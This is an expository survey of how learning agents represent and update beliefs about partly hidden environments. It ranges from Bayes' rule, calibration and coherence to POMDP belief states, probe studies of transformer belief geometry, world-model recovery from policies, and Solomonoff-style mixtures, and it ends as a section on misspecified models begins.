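# How learning agents represent, update and calibrate beliefs about an unknown environment

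## Beliefs, evidence and the standards for judging them

In philosophy, statistics and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a person, a robot, a trading program or a language model. Its environment is whatever produces the observations. Usually the agent sees only part of its environment. A chess player sees the whole board, but a card player sees her own hand and perhaps some of the dealer's cards, not the discards or the next card in the deck. She has to act on beliefs about the hidden cards, which she infers from what she has seen and what she remembers. Observations can also be wrong, as when a thermometer sticks, a witness lies or a medical test comes back positive for a healthy patient.

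A card player may know how many cards the deck holds and how the dealer shuffles, and lack only the present state of the game, meaning which card is where. Or she may not know the rules by which states change, because the deck might be short of aces or the dealer might cheat. A good memory helps a lot in working out the present state, but to learn the rules she needs many deals and some way of generalizing from them.

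Trpin and Justin's *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* uses a textbook example with four events (clouds, rain, a running lawn sprinkler and wet grass) to simulate agents that learn from unreliable evidence. Half of all days are cloudy, rain falls on 80% of cloudy days and 20% of clear ones, the sprinkler runs mostly on clear days, and either rain or the sprinkler nearly always wets the grass. An agent that knows all these probabilities and sees wet grass still does not know whether it rained, but it can calculate that the probability of rain has risen from 50% to about 71%. The agents in the simulations know which event depends on which, but they do not know the exact probabilities and have to estimate them from repeated observations. An agent that did not know the dependencies either would face a harder problem.

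### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. First, at any one time they should obey the laws of probability: no credence is negative, the credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. Second, when evidence arrives, the agent should conditionalize. It sets its credence in each possibility that the evidence rules out to 0, then multiplies the other credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. This preserves the ratios among the remaining credences, which seems right because the evidence is true in all the remaining possibilities and so gives no reason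 to favour one over another.

The prior is the credence before the evidence and the posterior is the credence after it. Bayes' rule computes the posterior for a hypothesis H from evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The bar means "given". P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a standard example. One person in a hundred has a certain medical condition, and a test comes back positive for 95% of the people who have it and 5% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and 95 of them test positive, but so do 495 of the 9,900 who don't have it. A patient with a positive result is one of 590, of whom 95 have the condition, so her credence that she has it should be about 0.16. The positive result multiplied the odds by 19, but they started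 at 1 to 99, a prior that anyone who answers "95%" has left out.

The rule requires a prior but does not supply one. If an agent has seen a hundred ravens, all black, its prior determines whether it should expect the next one to be black. If the prior makes each raven's colour independent of the others, with a 0.5 chance of black, the agent's credence that the next raven is black stays at 0.5 however many black ravens it sees. This breaks no law of probability. Some philosophers accept any prior that obeys those laws. Others add requirements, for example that the agent spread its credence evenly unless it has a reason not to.

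A prior of exactly 0 causes a special kind of trouble, because zero scaled up is still zero and no evidence can revive the hypothesis by conditionalization. Some philosophers therefore forbid zero credence in anything logically possible. (This is harder to obey than it sounds. An agent that spreads its credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives credence 0 to the coin's being exactly fair.)

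### Accuracy and calibration

In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth-value (1 for true, 0 for false) and judges it by how close it comes to that value. Unlike a guess, which is either right or wrong, an estimate can be good without being exactly right. For example, 1/4 is a good estimate of the truth-value of "the top card of this shuffled deck is a spade", even though that value is either 0 or 1.

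The two usual measures of how close forecasts are to outcomes are penalties, so lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, averaged over all the forecasts. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a log loss of 0.22 if it rains, or 0.64 and 1.61 if it stays dry. The Brier score for a single forecast is never more than 1, but log loss is infinite if an event happens after the forecaster gave it a probability of zero.

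Squaring the difference between credence and truth value makes the Brier score strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use this term for scoring rules under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating her real probabilities. Log loss is also strictly proper. (Gneiting and Raftery write both scores as rewards, with the signs reversed.) The absolute difference is not strictly proper, as an example from Joyce shows. Take a fair die and the six claims "face 1 will not come up", "face 2 will not come up" and so on. The sensible credence in each is 5/6, which gives an expected penalty of 0.28 per claim under the absolute difference. If the agent reports credence 1 in all six claims, the expected penalty falls to 0.17, although the claims together imply that the die will land on no face.

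The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the extra log loss a forecaster should expect from using distribution p when outcomes follow distribution q, and it equals the sum, over all outcomes, of q × log(q/p). If it rains on 80% of days and she says 50% every day, the excess is about 0.19 per day. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, and swapping them generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Trpin and Justin can grade their simulated agents with it because they wrote the true distribution themselves. Outside a simulation, graders usually have only outcomes, so they use the Brier score or log loss instead.

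Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Joyce thinks this idea is close to what a credence means, because it is hard to see what someone could mean by a credence of 0.3 if she did not expect claims with similar evidence to come true about three times in ten.

Calibration alone is a weak standard. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but her forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about forecasts that simply repeat the historical record. They want forecasts to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. A sharp forecast concentrates probability on few outcomes.

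### Three properties called "consistency"

Accuracy and calibration compare beliefs with what happens. Much writing about belief instead appeals to "consistency" or "coherence", which compare beliefs only with one another. Authors use these two terms for at least three different properties.

An agent's credences are probabilistically coherent if they obey the laws of probability at a given time. An agent with credence 0.75 in rain and 0.25 in no rain is coherent. If its credence in no rain were 0.30 instead, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, it would be incoherent, because the two credences would sum to 1.05. A bookmaker could then sell it a pair of bets that together lose money whether or not it rains.

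The martingale property requires an agent's current credence to equal the average credence it expects to hold later. A doctor whose credence in a diagnosis is 0.60, but who expects tomorrow's scan to leave her at 0.70 on average, violates this property. Liang asks, in effect, why she hasn't already changed her mind if she expects to move in that direction. In the medical test above, a positive result has probability 0.059 and raises the credence from 0.01 to 0.161, while a negative result has probability 0.941 and lowers it to about 0.0005. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, equals the prior of 0.01.

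This rules out only changes whose direction the agent could have predicted. The agent can still learn, and even change its mind drastically. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) adds that if the data come from the true hypothesis, the credence in that hypothesis rises on average. Liang's numbers show how both facts can hold. For a patient who is ill, the credence that she is ill rises from 0.01 to 0.15 on average. For a healthy patient, it falls to a little under 0.009. The agent does not know which patient it has and considers healthy patients 99 times as likely, so the large rise and the small fall cancel on average.

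Researchers now use the property to test language models. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's prior predicts the direction of its update, and treats such predictability as a sign of entrenched belief. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to agents built on language models. The "coherence" in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) is a related property, meaning that a model's beliefs do not shift systematically as it generates more answers.

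An agent can pass the martingale test without responding properly to evidence. One that ignores all evidence and never changes its beliefs passes trivially. More generally, Liang shows that any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior could have come from some signal, at least when the prior rules nothing out. So we cannot tell from the prior and posteriors alone whether an agent ignored strong evidence or saw only weak evidence. An agent can also fail the test even though its reasoning is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who is confident that she is eating spaghetti tonight, and equally confident that in a year she will have forgotten and will have a low credence in it, so she expects her credence to fall.

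Whether beliefs support each other depends on their content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example with three propositions: John was at the scene of the robbery, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None follows logically from the others, but each is more probable if the other two are true, which is how the philosopher C. I. Lewis defined this kind of coherence. By contrast, "the restaurant is crowded" and "the restaurant has many free tables" each make the other less probable.

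The encyclopedia entry explicitly distinguishes this from obeying the probability axioms. An agent's credences can satisfy the axioms even when its beliefs do not support one another. For example, an agent might believe that a certain chair is brown, that electrons have negative charge and that today is Thursday, each with credence 0.9, and regard the three as unrelated.

Much of the confusion about whether consistency conflicts with evidence comes from failing to distinguish probabilistic coherence, the martingale property and mutual support. Conditionalizing on evidence cannot break probabilistic coherence, because the scaling step makes the probabilities sum to 1 again. An agent that expects to conditionalize automatically has the martingale property. Neither property gives the agent a reason to disregard evidence, but mutual support can. Suppose a hotel clerk in a distant city reports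 that John checked in an hour before the robbery. The agent's beliefs about John now support one another much less well, and it could avoid this by disregarding the clerk's report.

That would sometimes be right, because clerks make mistakes. An agent that knew how often they do could conditionalize on the fact that the clerk *said* so and allow for the chance of error. It would then need no separate rule for protecting its story. The problem is harder when the agent does not know how reliable its sources are.

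### Coherent and badly wrong

Beliefs can be internally consistent and still be false. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a forecaster that gives probability 1 to all stock prices rising by exactly 150%. Its probabilities for individual stocks, the whole market and any combination of events are consistent with each other. It also expects its beliefs to stay exactly the same, so it has the martingale property. If no stock rises by exactly 150%, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and an infinite log loss on each stock's predicted rise, and the events to which it gave 100% happen 0% of the time. It cannot correct its beliefs by Bayes' rule, because that would require dividing by the probability it gave to the actual prices, which is 0.

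An incoherent agent can easily be closer to the truth. If it rains, the agent with credences 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain has a mean Brier score of 0.08, while a perfectly coherent agent with 0.20 and 0.80 scores 0.64. (Some coherent pair would have beaten the incoherent one whatever the weather, which is part of the case for coherence, but that is no help to an agent that settles on the wrong coherent pair.)

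An old objection to judging beliefs by how well they support each other is that a system of beliefs can be coherent but cut off from the world. For any such system, there may also be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. Most philosophers who treat mutual support as central respond by giving some special standing to beliefs close to observation.

Still, consistency has a large practical advantage, because an agent or its auditor can check it immediately, whereas checking accuracy and calibration requires outcomes that may be years away or may never come. Trpin and Justin's simulations also suggest that protecting the mutual support among beliefs can help. Agents that rejected evidence that disturbed their beliefs ended up closer to the truth when much of the evidence was randomly wrong, but further from it when the errors were few or all in the same direction.

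The first question is which ways of representing beliefs, and which rules for updating them, give an agent accurate and calibrated beliefs about an environment it cannot fully see. The second is when protecting the consistency of its existing beliefs helps the agent form such beliefs, and when it stops the agent from correcting its mistakes.

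## Belief states, and how trained networks represent them

An agent can know every rule of its environment and still not know where it is. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that has a correct map of an office building but unreliable wheels and sensors. It sometimes overshoots a turn, and a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction. The robot can rarely identify a junction from one observation, so it has to combine what it sees now with its memory of past observations and actions.

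### Tracking a hidden state

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of sets of states, actions and possible observations, along with three functions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a takes the environment from state s to state s′. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability that the agent observes o after action a takes the environment to s′. The reward function gives the average payoff of each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent knows all three functions but never sees the state itself.

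What it can keep is a belief state b, which gives a probability b(s) to every state s. After taking action a and observing o, it computes a new belief state b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum is a prediction. For each state s′, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways the agent could have got there from its possible previous states. The agent then applies Bayes' rule with this prediction as its prior, multiplying by the likelihood of the observation in s′ and normalizing. Engineers call the whole procedure a Bayes filter.

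Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate belief updating with a robot in a row of four squares. The robot can recognize the third square, its goal, but the other three look alike. Each move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time and the opposite direction otherwise, and the robot stays put if it hits an end wall. At first it is equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4. After it tries to move east, but before it looks, it should assign probabilities of about 0.07 to square 1, 0.30 to square 2, 0.33 to the goal and 0.30 to square 4. If it then doesn't see the goal, it rules that square out and rescales the probabilities of squares 1, 2 and 4 to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second eastward move without seeing the goal, it assigns 0.74 to square 4, even though every square it has seen looks the same.

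The prediction step is consistent with the martingale property. The robot's credence that it is in square 4 starts at 0.33, and the expected value of that number after the first move is 0.30, but "I am in square 4 now" is a different proposition at each step. The robot's credence that it *will be* in square 4 after the move is 0.30 from the start. Looking then changes this credence to 0 (with probability one third) or 0.45 (with probability two thirds), which average to 0.30.

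The belief state is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that given the belief state, the full record of actions and observations adds no information about the present state or the future. This follows from the Markov assumption that the past affects the future only through the present state. The belief state already contains all the information the history provides about the present state, so the robot can discard its records and keep only four numbers, even after a million steps.

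The robot needs the probabilities of all the squares, though, not just the most likely square. A robot that is nearly certain of its position and one that is badly lost may have the same best guess, but the lost one should perhaps stop and read a sign. A POMDP needs no special rule for this, because reading a sign is an action like any other, which takes time and affects what the robot will observe.

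In one well-known case, a best guess is enough to act on. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes systems that move linearly, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. The belief state is then also a bell curve, which the Kalman filter computes exactly. If costs are quadratic, the best controller acts as if the centre of that curve were the true state. The office robot can't use this shortcut if its belief is split between the northeast corner of the fourth floor and the same corner of the seventh, because the average of the two is somewhere it almost certainly isn't.

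### The tiger problem

Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman posed a smaller puzzle in 1994. An agent faces two closed doors, and a tiger is equally likely to be behind either. The agent can open a door or listen. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's door 85% of the time and from the other door 15% of the time.

Suppose the first growl comes from the left. The tiger does not move, so the prediction step changes nothing. Weighting by the likelihoods gives 0.5 × 0.85 for the left door and 0.5 × 0.15 for the right, which normalize to a credence of 0.85 in "left". If a second growl also comes from the left, the weights are 0.85 × 0.85 and 0.15 × 0.15, and the credence rises to about 0.97. If a third comes from the right, it cancels one of the earlier two, and the credence falls back to 0.85.

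Only the difference between the two counts matters. Seven growls from the left and five from the right leave the agent at 0.97, exactly where two from the left and none from the right would. (This holds only because the agent knows the 85% figure. If it didn't, it couldn't discard the rest of the record, since seven against five suggests that its hearing is poor.)

The puzzle also shows why the agent needs the probability as well as the best guess. Suppose it gains 10 for opening the safe door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's and loses 1 each time it listens. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door would lose 6.5 on average. After two growls from the left, it would gain about 6.7. The best guess in both cases is that the tiger is on the left, but after only one growl the agent should listen again.

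### Predictions in place of hidden states

An agent never observes hidden states directly, so it can be hard to learn which ones an environment has. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman and Sutton, 2001) proposes predictive state representations, which describe the agent's current situation by its predictions for a set of tests instead of by hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions.

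In the tiger problem, the agent needs to store only its prediction for one test, which is listening and hearing a growl from the left. If the agent's credence that the tiger is behind the left door is b, it predicts this growl with probability 0.85b + 0.15(1 − b), which is 0.745 when b is 0.85. Because b can be recovered from this probability, an agent that stores 0.745 and has no concept of a tiger can predict growls as well as one that stores the credence of 0.85.

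In a linear representation, every other prediction is a weighted sum of the stored ones. Littman and Sutton prove that such a representation never needs more predictions than the smallest equivalent POMDP has states. Without the restriction to weighted sums, far fewer may be enough. One example is a machine with five hidden positions in a row and two buttons. "Float" moves it one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would take it past an end. "Reset" sends it to the far right, and a light flashes only if it was already there. A belief state for this machine covers all five positions, but it is enough to store two predictions, the probability of a flash if the agent resets now and the probability of a flash if it floats once and then resets. These are 1 and 0.5 just after a reset, 0.5 and 0.5 after one float, and 0.5 and 0.375 after two. Each pair determines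 the next, though not by a linear formula.

Littman and Sutton argue that representations of this kind may be easier to learn and may depend less on an accurate prior model. The agent can check a prediction for a test by carrying out the test, but it cannot check a probability for a hidden position this way.

### What networks store when they learn only to predict

Similarly, a neural network that learns to predict its next observation needs much of the information in a belief state to predict well, even though it never receives the hidden states and isn't explicitly trained to keep a belief state.

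Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, looked for that information in networks that learned to predict views of simulated rooms and mazes. In their simplest world, an agent wandered at random around a square room and saw only the small patch around it. They trained a separate classifier to guess the agent's position from the network's internal state, keeping the network unaffected by this training. While the agent saw only bare floor, the classifier's guesses spread over many positions. When a wall came into view at step 32, they narrowed to three neighbouring positions, and about 20 steps later the uncertainty was gone. So the network's internal state carried information about both the agent's position and how uncertain that position was.

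Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started the work on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They designed the hidden process themselves, so they could calculate the correct belief state for every input and compare it with the network's representation.

Their main example, Mess3, is much like a tiger problem with three doors and a tiger that sometimes moves. It has three hidden states. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each, then emits a letter, A, B or C. Each state has its own letter, which it emits 85% of the time. An observer who starts with no idea of the state should have credence 0.85 in A's state after seeing an A, and about 0.97 after a second A. If the second letter is a B instead, the credences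 should be 0.36 for A's state, 0.59 for B's and 0.05 for C's. The B counts for more than the A because the state may have changed since the A.

Three probabilities that sum to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner means that one possibility has probability 1. Updating on a new letter maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself, shifted toward that letter's corner. Updating on the next letter does the same to the copy. The 59,049 possible sequences of ten letters therefore give points that form a fractal pattern of copies within copies.

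Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict the next letter. They then recorded its residual stream, a list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that best approximated the correct belief probabilities. Plotting those sums produced the fractal.

A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern that means little, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal was absent before training and emerged gradually, and networks that predicted better matched it more closely. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

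In Mess3, different belief states give different probabilities for the next letter, so the network might have stored only its next-letter forecast. A second process, RRXOR, distinguishes belief states from next-symbol forecasts. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a predictor must remember the first to predict the third. The process has 36 distinct belief states, many with the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) far better than distances between next-bit forecasts (R² = 0.31). The researchers found this pattern only by combining activations from all the layers. The last layer only has to produce the next forecast, so distinctions that matter only for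 later bits can be lost before that layer.

These results don't settle whether the network stores beliefs about hidden states or predictions of tests. The probability of any future string of letters is a weighted sum of the belief-state probabilities, so a linear map that recovers the belief state also recovers the predictions. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same strings. They expect a network to represent beliefs over the states of the smallest one, since nothing in the data favours a larger one.

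A linear map also might not have worked. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Because the task doesn't require a linear representation, finding one in trained networks is evidence about what training produces.

### How attention approximates the update

A Bayes filter processes observations one at a time, and each update depends on the result of the previous one. A transformer processes all the positions in its input in parallel. At each position, its attention heads build a weighted sum of vectors from that position and the ones before it. In the first layer, each of those vectors depends only on its own letter and position. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out what a network can do under this restriction in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*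 (2025). They trained single-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and found that the final activations formed a fractal matching the correct belief states, while the activations just after the attention step formed a different fractal.

They derive the intermediate fractal from what they call a constrained belief update. Write S for the present hidden state, and let k run over all the letters so far:

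belief(S) = P(S) + Σₖ ( P(S | letter k) − P(S) )

The network starts with the belief an observer would hold before seeing any letters. For each letter, it then adds the shift that letter alone would cause in the belief about the current state. No shift depends on the other letters, so the network can compute all the shifts at once.

For weak evidence, the constrained update is close to exact. In one experiment, a letter indicated the right state 60% of the time and the state changed on 30% of steps. After two As, the constrained update gives A's state 0.75, while exact updating gives 0.73. The gap grows over a long run of As, where the constrained belief approaches 0.93 and the exact one only 0.82. This is because a further A should add little once the observer is already fairly sure, and simple addition doesn't account for that.

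The parts of the trained networks matched this account in detail. Each letter's vector pointed toward that letter's corner of the triangle. The attention weights hardly depended on which letters appeared and fell with distance, in proportion to (1 − 3x)ⁿ for a letter n steps back, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. In the example x is 0.15, so each step back multiplies a letter's influence by 0.55.

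The formula also predicts that a single attention head can't fully represent the beliefs when x is above one third, which makes 1 − 3x negative. At x = 0.4, the process leaves its state 80% of the time, so an A now is evidence against A's state one step later and weak evidence for it two steps later. A single head can't produce these alternating signs because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head formed an incomplete version of the geometry and predicted worse. Adding a second head supplied the negative terms, and the networks then matched the equation.

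After attention, a feed-forward layer transforms each position's vector separately, turning the constrained fractal into the exact one. Piotrowski and colleagues do not work out the mathematics of this step. Their equation fits the intermediate pattern best when letters are right between 20% and 60% of the time, and gradually worse outside that range. That makes sense because a letter that is right a third of the time carries no information, and for evidence near that point, adding small shifts gives almost the same result as multiplying by likelihoods. With strong evidence, addition can produce impossible probabilities. In the 2024 version of Mess3, two As in a row would give A's state a "probability" of 1.29.

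### Several hidden processes at once

Mess3 has three states, but realistic environments have many more because they consist of parts. If five parts have three states each, there are 243 combinations, and a full belief state needs 242 numbers (the last probability follows from the rest). An agent that keeps a separate belief about each part needs only two numbers per part, or ten in total. This loses no information as long as the agent's observations never make the parts statistically dependent.

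Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns a joint belief state or a factored one. They ran five hidden processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3, and combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 symbols. The network saw only these symbols, with nothing to mark the five components. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations, whereas a full joint belief state would have needed 135. Each process had its own roughly two-dimensional subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. Networks with ample room for the full joint belief state also learned the factored form.

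The researchers then replaced some symbols at random. This links the processes, because a symbol that looks very unlikely given the first process is probably noise, and so carries no information about the other four either. Keeping a separate belief about each process therefore loses some accuracy. At every noise level, the networks still fell to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and those trained on noisier data expanded only later to recover the lost accuracy. With 20% noise, they stayed close to separate beliefs. Older recurrent networks showed the same tendency less clearly.

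An agent that multiplies separate beliefs together has probabilistically coherent credences, but they are less accurate than they could be because they leave out correlations. Checking the credences for coherence would not reveal this.

### Whether the network uses what it stores

All these experiments, except parts of Piotrowski and colleagues', rely on probes, which are regressions or classifiers that estimate some quantity from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In the 2024 paper, Shai and colleagues state that they had not tested whether their networks use the representation to perform Bayesian updates.

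A probe can also find a belief state that the network never computed. A recording of every past observation contains all the information in the belief state, so a powerful enough probe could do the updating itself. This is a concern with the classifiers of Guo and colleagues, which were small neural networks. A linear probe is much more limited. It could recover the constrained belief from a recording, because that belief is a weighted sum over the letters, but the exact belief state isn't such a sum. If a linear probe recovers the exact fractal, the network must have done the nonlinear part of the computation.

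To show that a network uses a belief state, one would have to alter the stored belief and see whether the predictions change to match. The one-head networks give some evidence of this, since they couldn't form the right geometry and also predicted worse. But having only one head may worsen predictions in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The 2024 experiments were also limited by size, since their hidden processes had only three to five states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues note that the full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could hold it only in compressed form. One way to compress it would be to keep separate beliefs about separate parts of the process, but so far the evidence for this comes from artificial data. The experiments also provide no evidence on whether the probabilities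 a language model states in words reflect any belief state inside it.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must have learned, based only on its behavior. Their agents see the state at every step, so the question is about the environment's rules rather than a hidden state. They use "world model" to mean an approximation of the transition function, though Zhu notes that people use the term for many different things, from video generators to learned simulators.

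The result depends on the definition of a general agent. Goals are made of steps such as "be in one of these states next" or "reach one of these states eventually". A goal can require up to n steps in order, and can include alternatives joined by "or". An agent is general to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving any such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The result also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

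Given all this, anyone who can query the agent's policy can estimate every transition probability p with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof extracts p from the agent's choices, much as one might find out a person's credence by offering her bets. Suppose p is the chance that pulling a lever in one room leads to a second room. The agent can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can press a red button first and then arrive in the second room on at most k of its next 20 pulls, or press a blue button first and arrive on more than k. Its first action shows which alternative it treats as more likely. As k rises, the agent should switch from blue to red. If p is 0.35, a perfect agent switches when k is around seven, and dividing the switching point by 20 gives an estimate of p.

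For a transition with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 101, the bound is about 0.075. For a transition with probability 0.01, it is about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. So even a rather capable agent may not have learned that some rare transitions happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, its policy puts no limits on the transition probabilities.

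The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives. This is encouraging, but one small artificial environment is weak evidence for a claim about agents in general.

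"Contain" in the paper's title means only that the policy determines the transition probabilities, so that someone could calculate them from it. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet this standard, although it never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. Probes have the same limitation. Unlike probing, the method of Richens and colleagues works without access to a network's activations, but it can miss what an agent knows if the agent plans badly. They also show that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, rather than in the real environment, the method recovers that model, including its mistakes. This version may be more useful for studying beliefs, though it assumes that the agent has a model.

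How much the theorem implies about real agents depends on the definition of generality. An agent might do well at everything its users ask but badly at goals few people have, such as landing in a certain room on at most seven of twenty tries. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) weakens the requirement by showing that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. The result also covers agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between red and blue by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate while revealing nothing.

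Cifuentes also extends the theorem to partially observable environments, but this extension doesn't show that agents need belief states. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true hidden states and set no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually pull the lever in the right room as often as the goal requires, whether or not it notices. Random wandering is therefore optimal after the first action, and the agent's only decision is the initial choice between red and blue. It has to know the transition probabilities to make that choice, but it never has to know where it is.

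Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent in a world where everything looks the same wouldn't need the transition probabilities either. A deadline would give the agent a reason to track its position. But then wandering at random would no longer be optimal, and he warns that the theorem might be false.

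## Learning when the environment's rules are unknown

Kaelbling and colleagues' robot had a correct map of its building. A robot without one has to learn the layout as well as its own position. It could start with a large set of possible maps, give each a credence, and update these credences as it makes observations.

An agent that doesn't know the environment's rules can make predictions using what statisticians call a Bayesian mixture. Each hypothesis about the environment assigns a probability to every possible observation, and the agent weights each hypothesis by its credence that the hypothesis is true. To predict the next observation, the agent averages the hypotheses' probabilities using these weights. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose an agent thinks that a coin lands heads either 30% or 80% of the time, and gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. It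 predicts heads with probability 0.55. If the coin lands heads, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and the agent's next prediction of heads is 0.66.

### How much a mixture can lose

Write M(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence of observations x, and h(x) for the probability that one hypothesis h gives to it. M(x) is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, and the term for h is its prior weight w times h(x). None of the terms is negative, so

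M(x) ≥ w × h(x)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into total log losses and reverses the inequality:

total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of h + ln(1/w)

An agent that predicts with a Bayesian mixture of a million hypotheses, equally weighted at the start, has a total log loss at most 13.8 nats higher than that of the best hypothesis, however many predictions it makes. If one of the hypotheses is true, the KL divergences between the true probabilities and the agent's forecasts sum to at most 13.8 nats on average. The agent should therefore expect to make at most 138 forecasts with a divergence of 0.1 nats or more, even if it keeps predicting forever.

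The derivation does not assume that h is true. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and of the weights as the agent's trust in them. If one expert keeps predicting better than the agent, the agent's trust in that expert grows until the agent is in effect copying the expert. The bound limits how much the agent can lose along the way. It holds even if all the experts are wrong, but then it only guarantees that the agent does nearly as well as the best of them.

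### A mixture over every computable hypothesis

An agent can add many hypotheses with little extra loss, since doubling their number adds at most 0.69 to its total log loss. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to a mixture over every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Demski and Garrabrant describe the mixture as the result of using random coin flips as the program for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A program of L bits has weight 2 to the power −L, which is the chance that the flips spell it out. Shorter programs therefore get more weight, which favours simple hypotheses. A program can also use the remaining flips as a source of randomness, so the mixture includes environments that involve chance.

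The bound then becomes L × ln 2. If a 1,000-bit program gives the true probabilities of what the agent sees, the total loss of Solomonoff's mixture over an unlimited future is at most 693 more than that program's. The L × ln 2 bound applies to any computable way of predicting, including ones nobody has thought of.

But no computer can calculate the mixture's predictions exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce the observed data and which run forever without doing so, and no algorithm can determine that for all programs. Running more programs for longer gives weights closer to the right ones, but there is no way to know how close.

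The weights also depend on the reference machine, the programming language used to measure program length. If a 200-bit interpreter translates from one language to another, switching languages changes the bound by at most 200 × ln 2, or about 139. That is negligible over a million observations but can matter more than the data when there are only fifty. One can even design a language in which an absurd hypothesis takes a single bit to write, so Solomonoff induction doesn't remove the need to choose a prior.

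The computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's mixture with a rule for choosing actions by their expected reward, and called the idealized agent AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI's guarantee for predictions does not extend to its actions. Existing proofs that AIXI or its variants act well all assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. One reason the guarantee does not extend to actions is that an agent sees only the results of what it does. If it wrongly believes that a door leads to disaster, it never opens the door, and it can go on predicting its observations well forever without discovering the mistake.

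### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. When this assumption is false, the agent's model is misspecified. For example, an agent that considers only biases of 0.3 and 0.8 for a coin has a misspecified model if the coin is fair.

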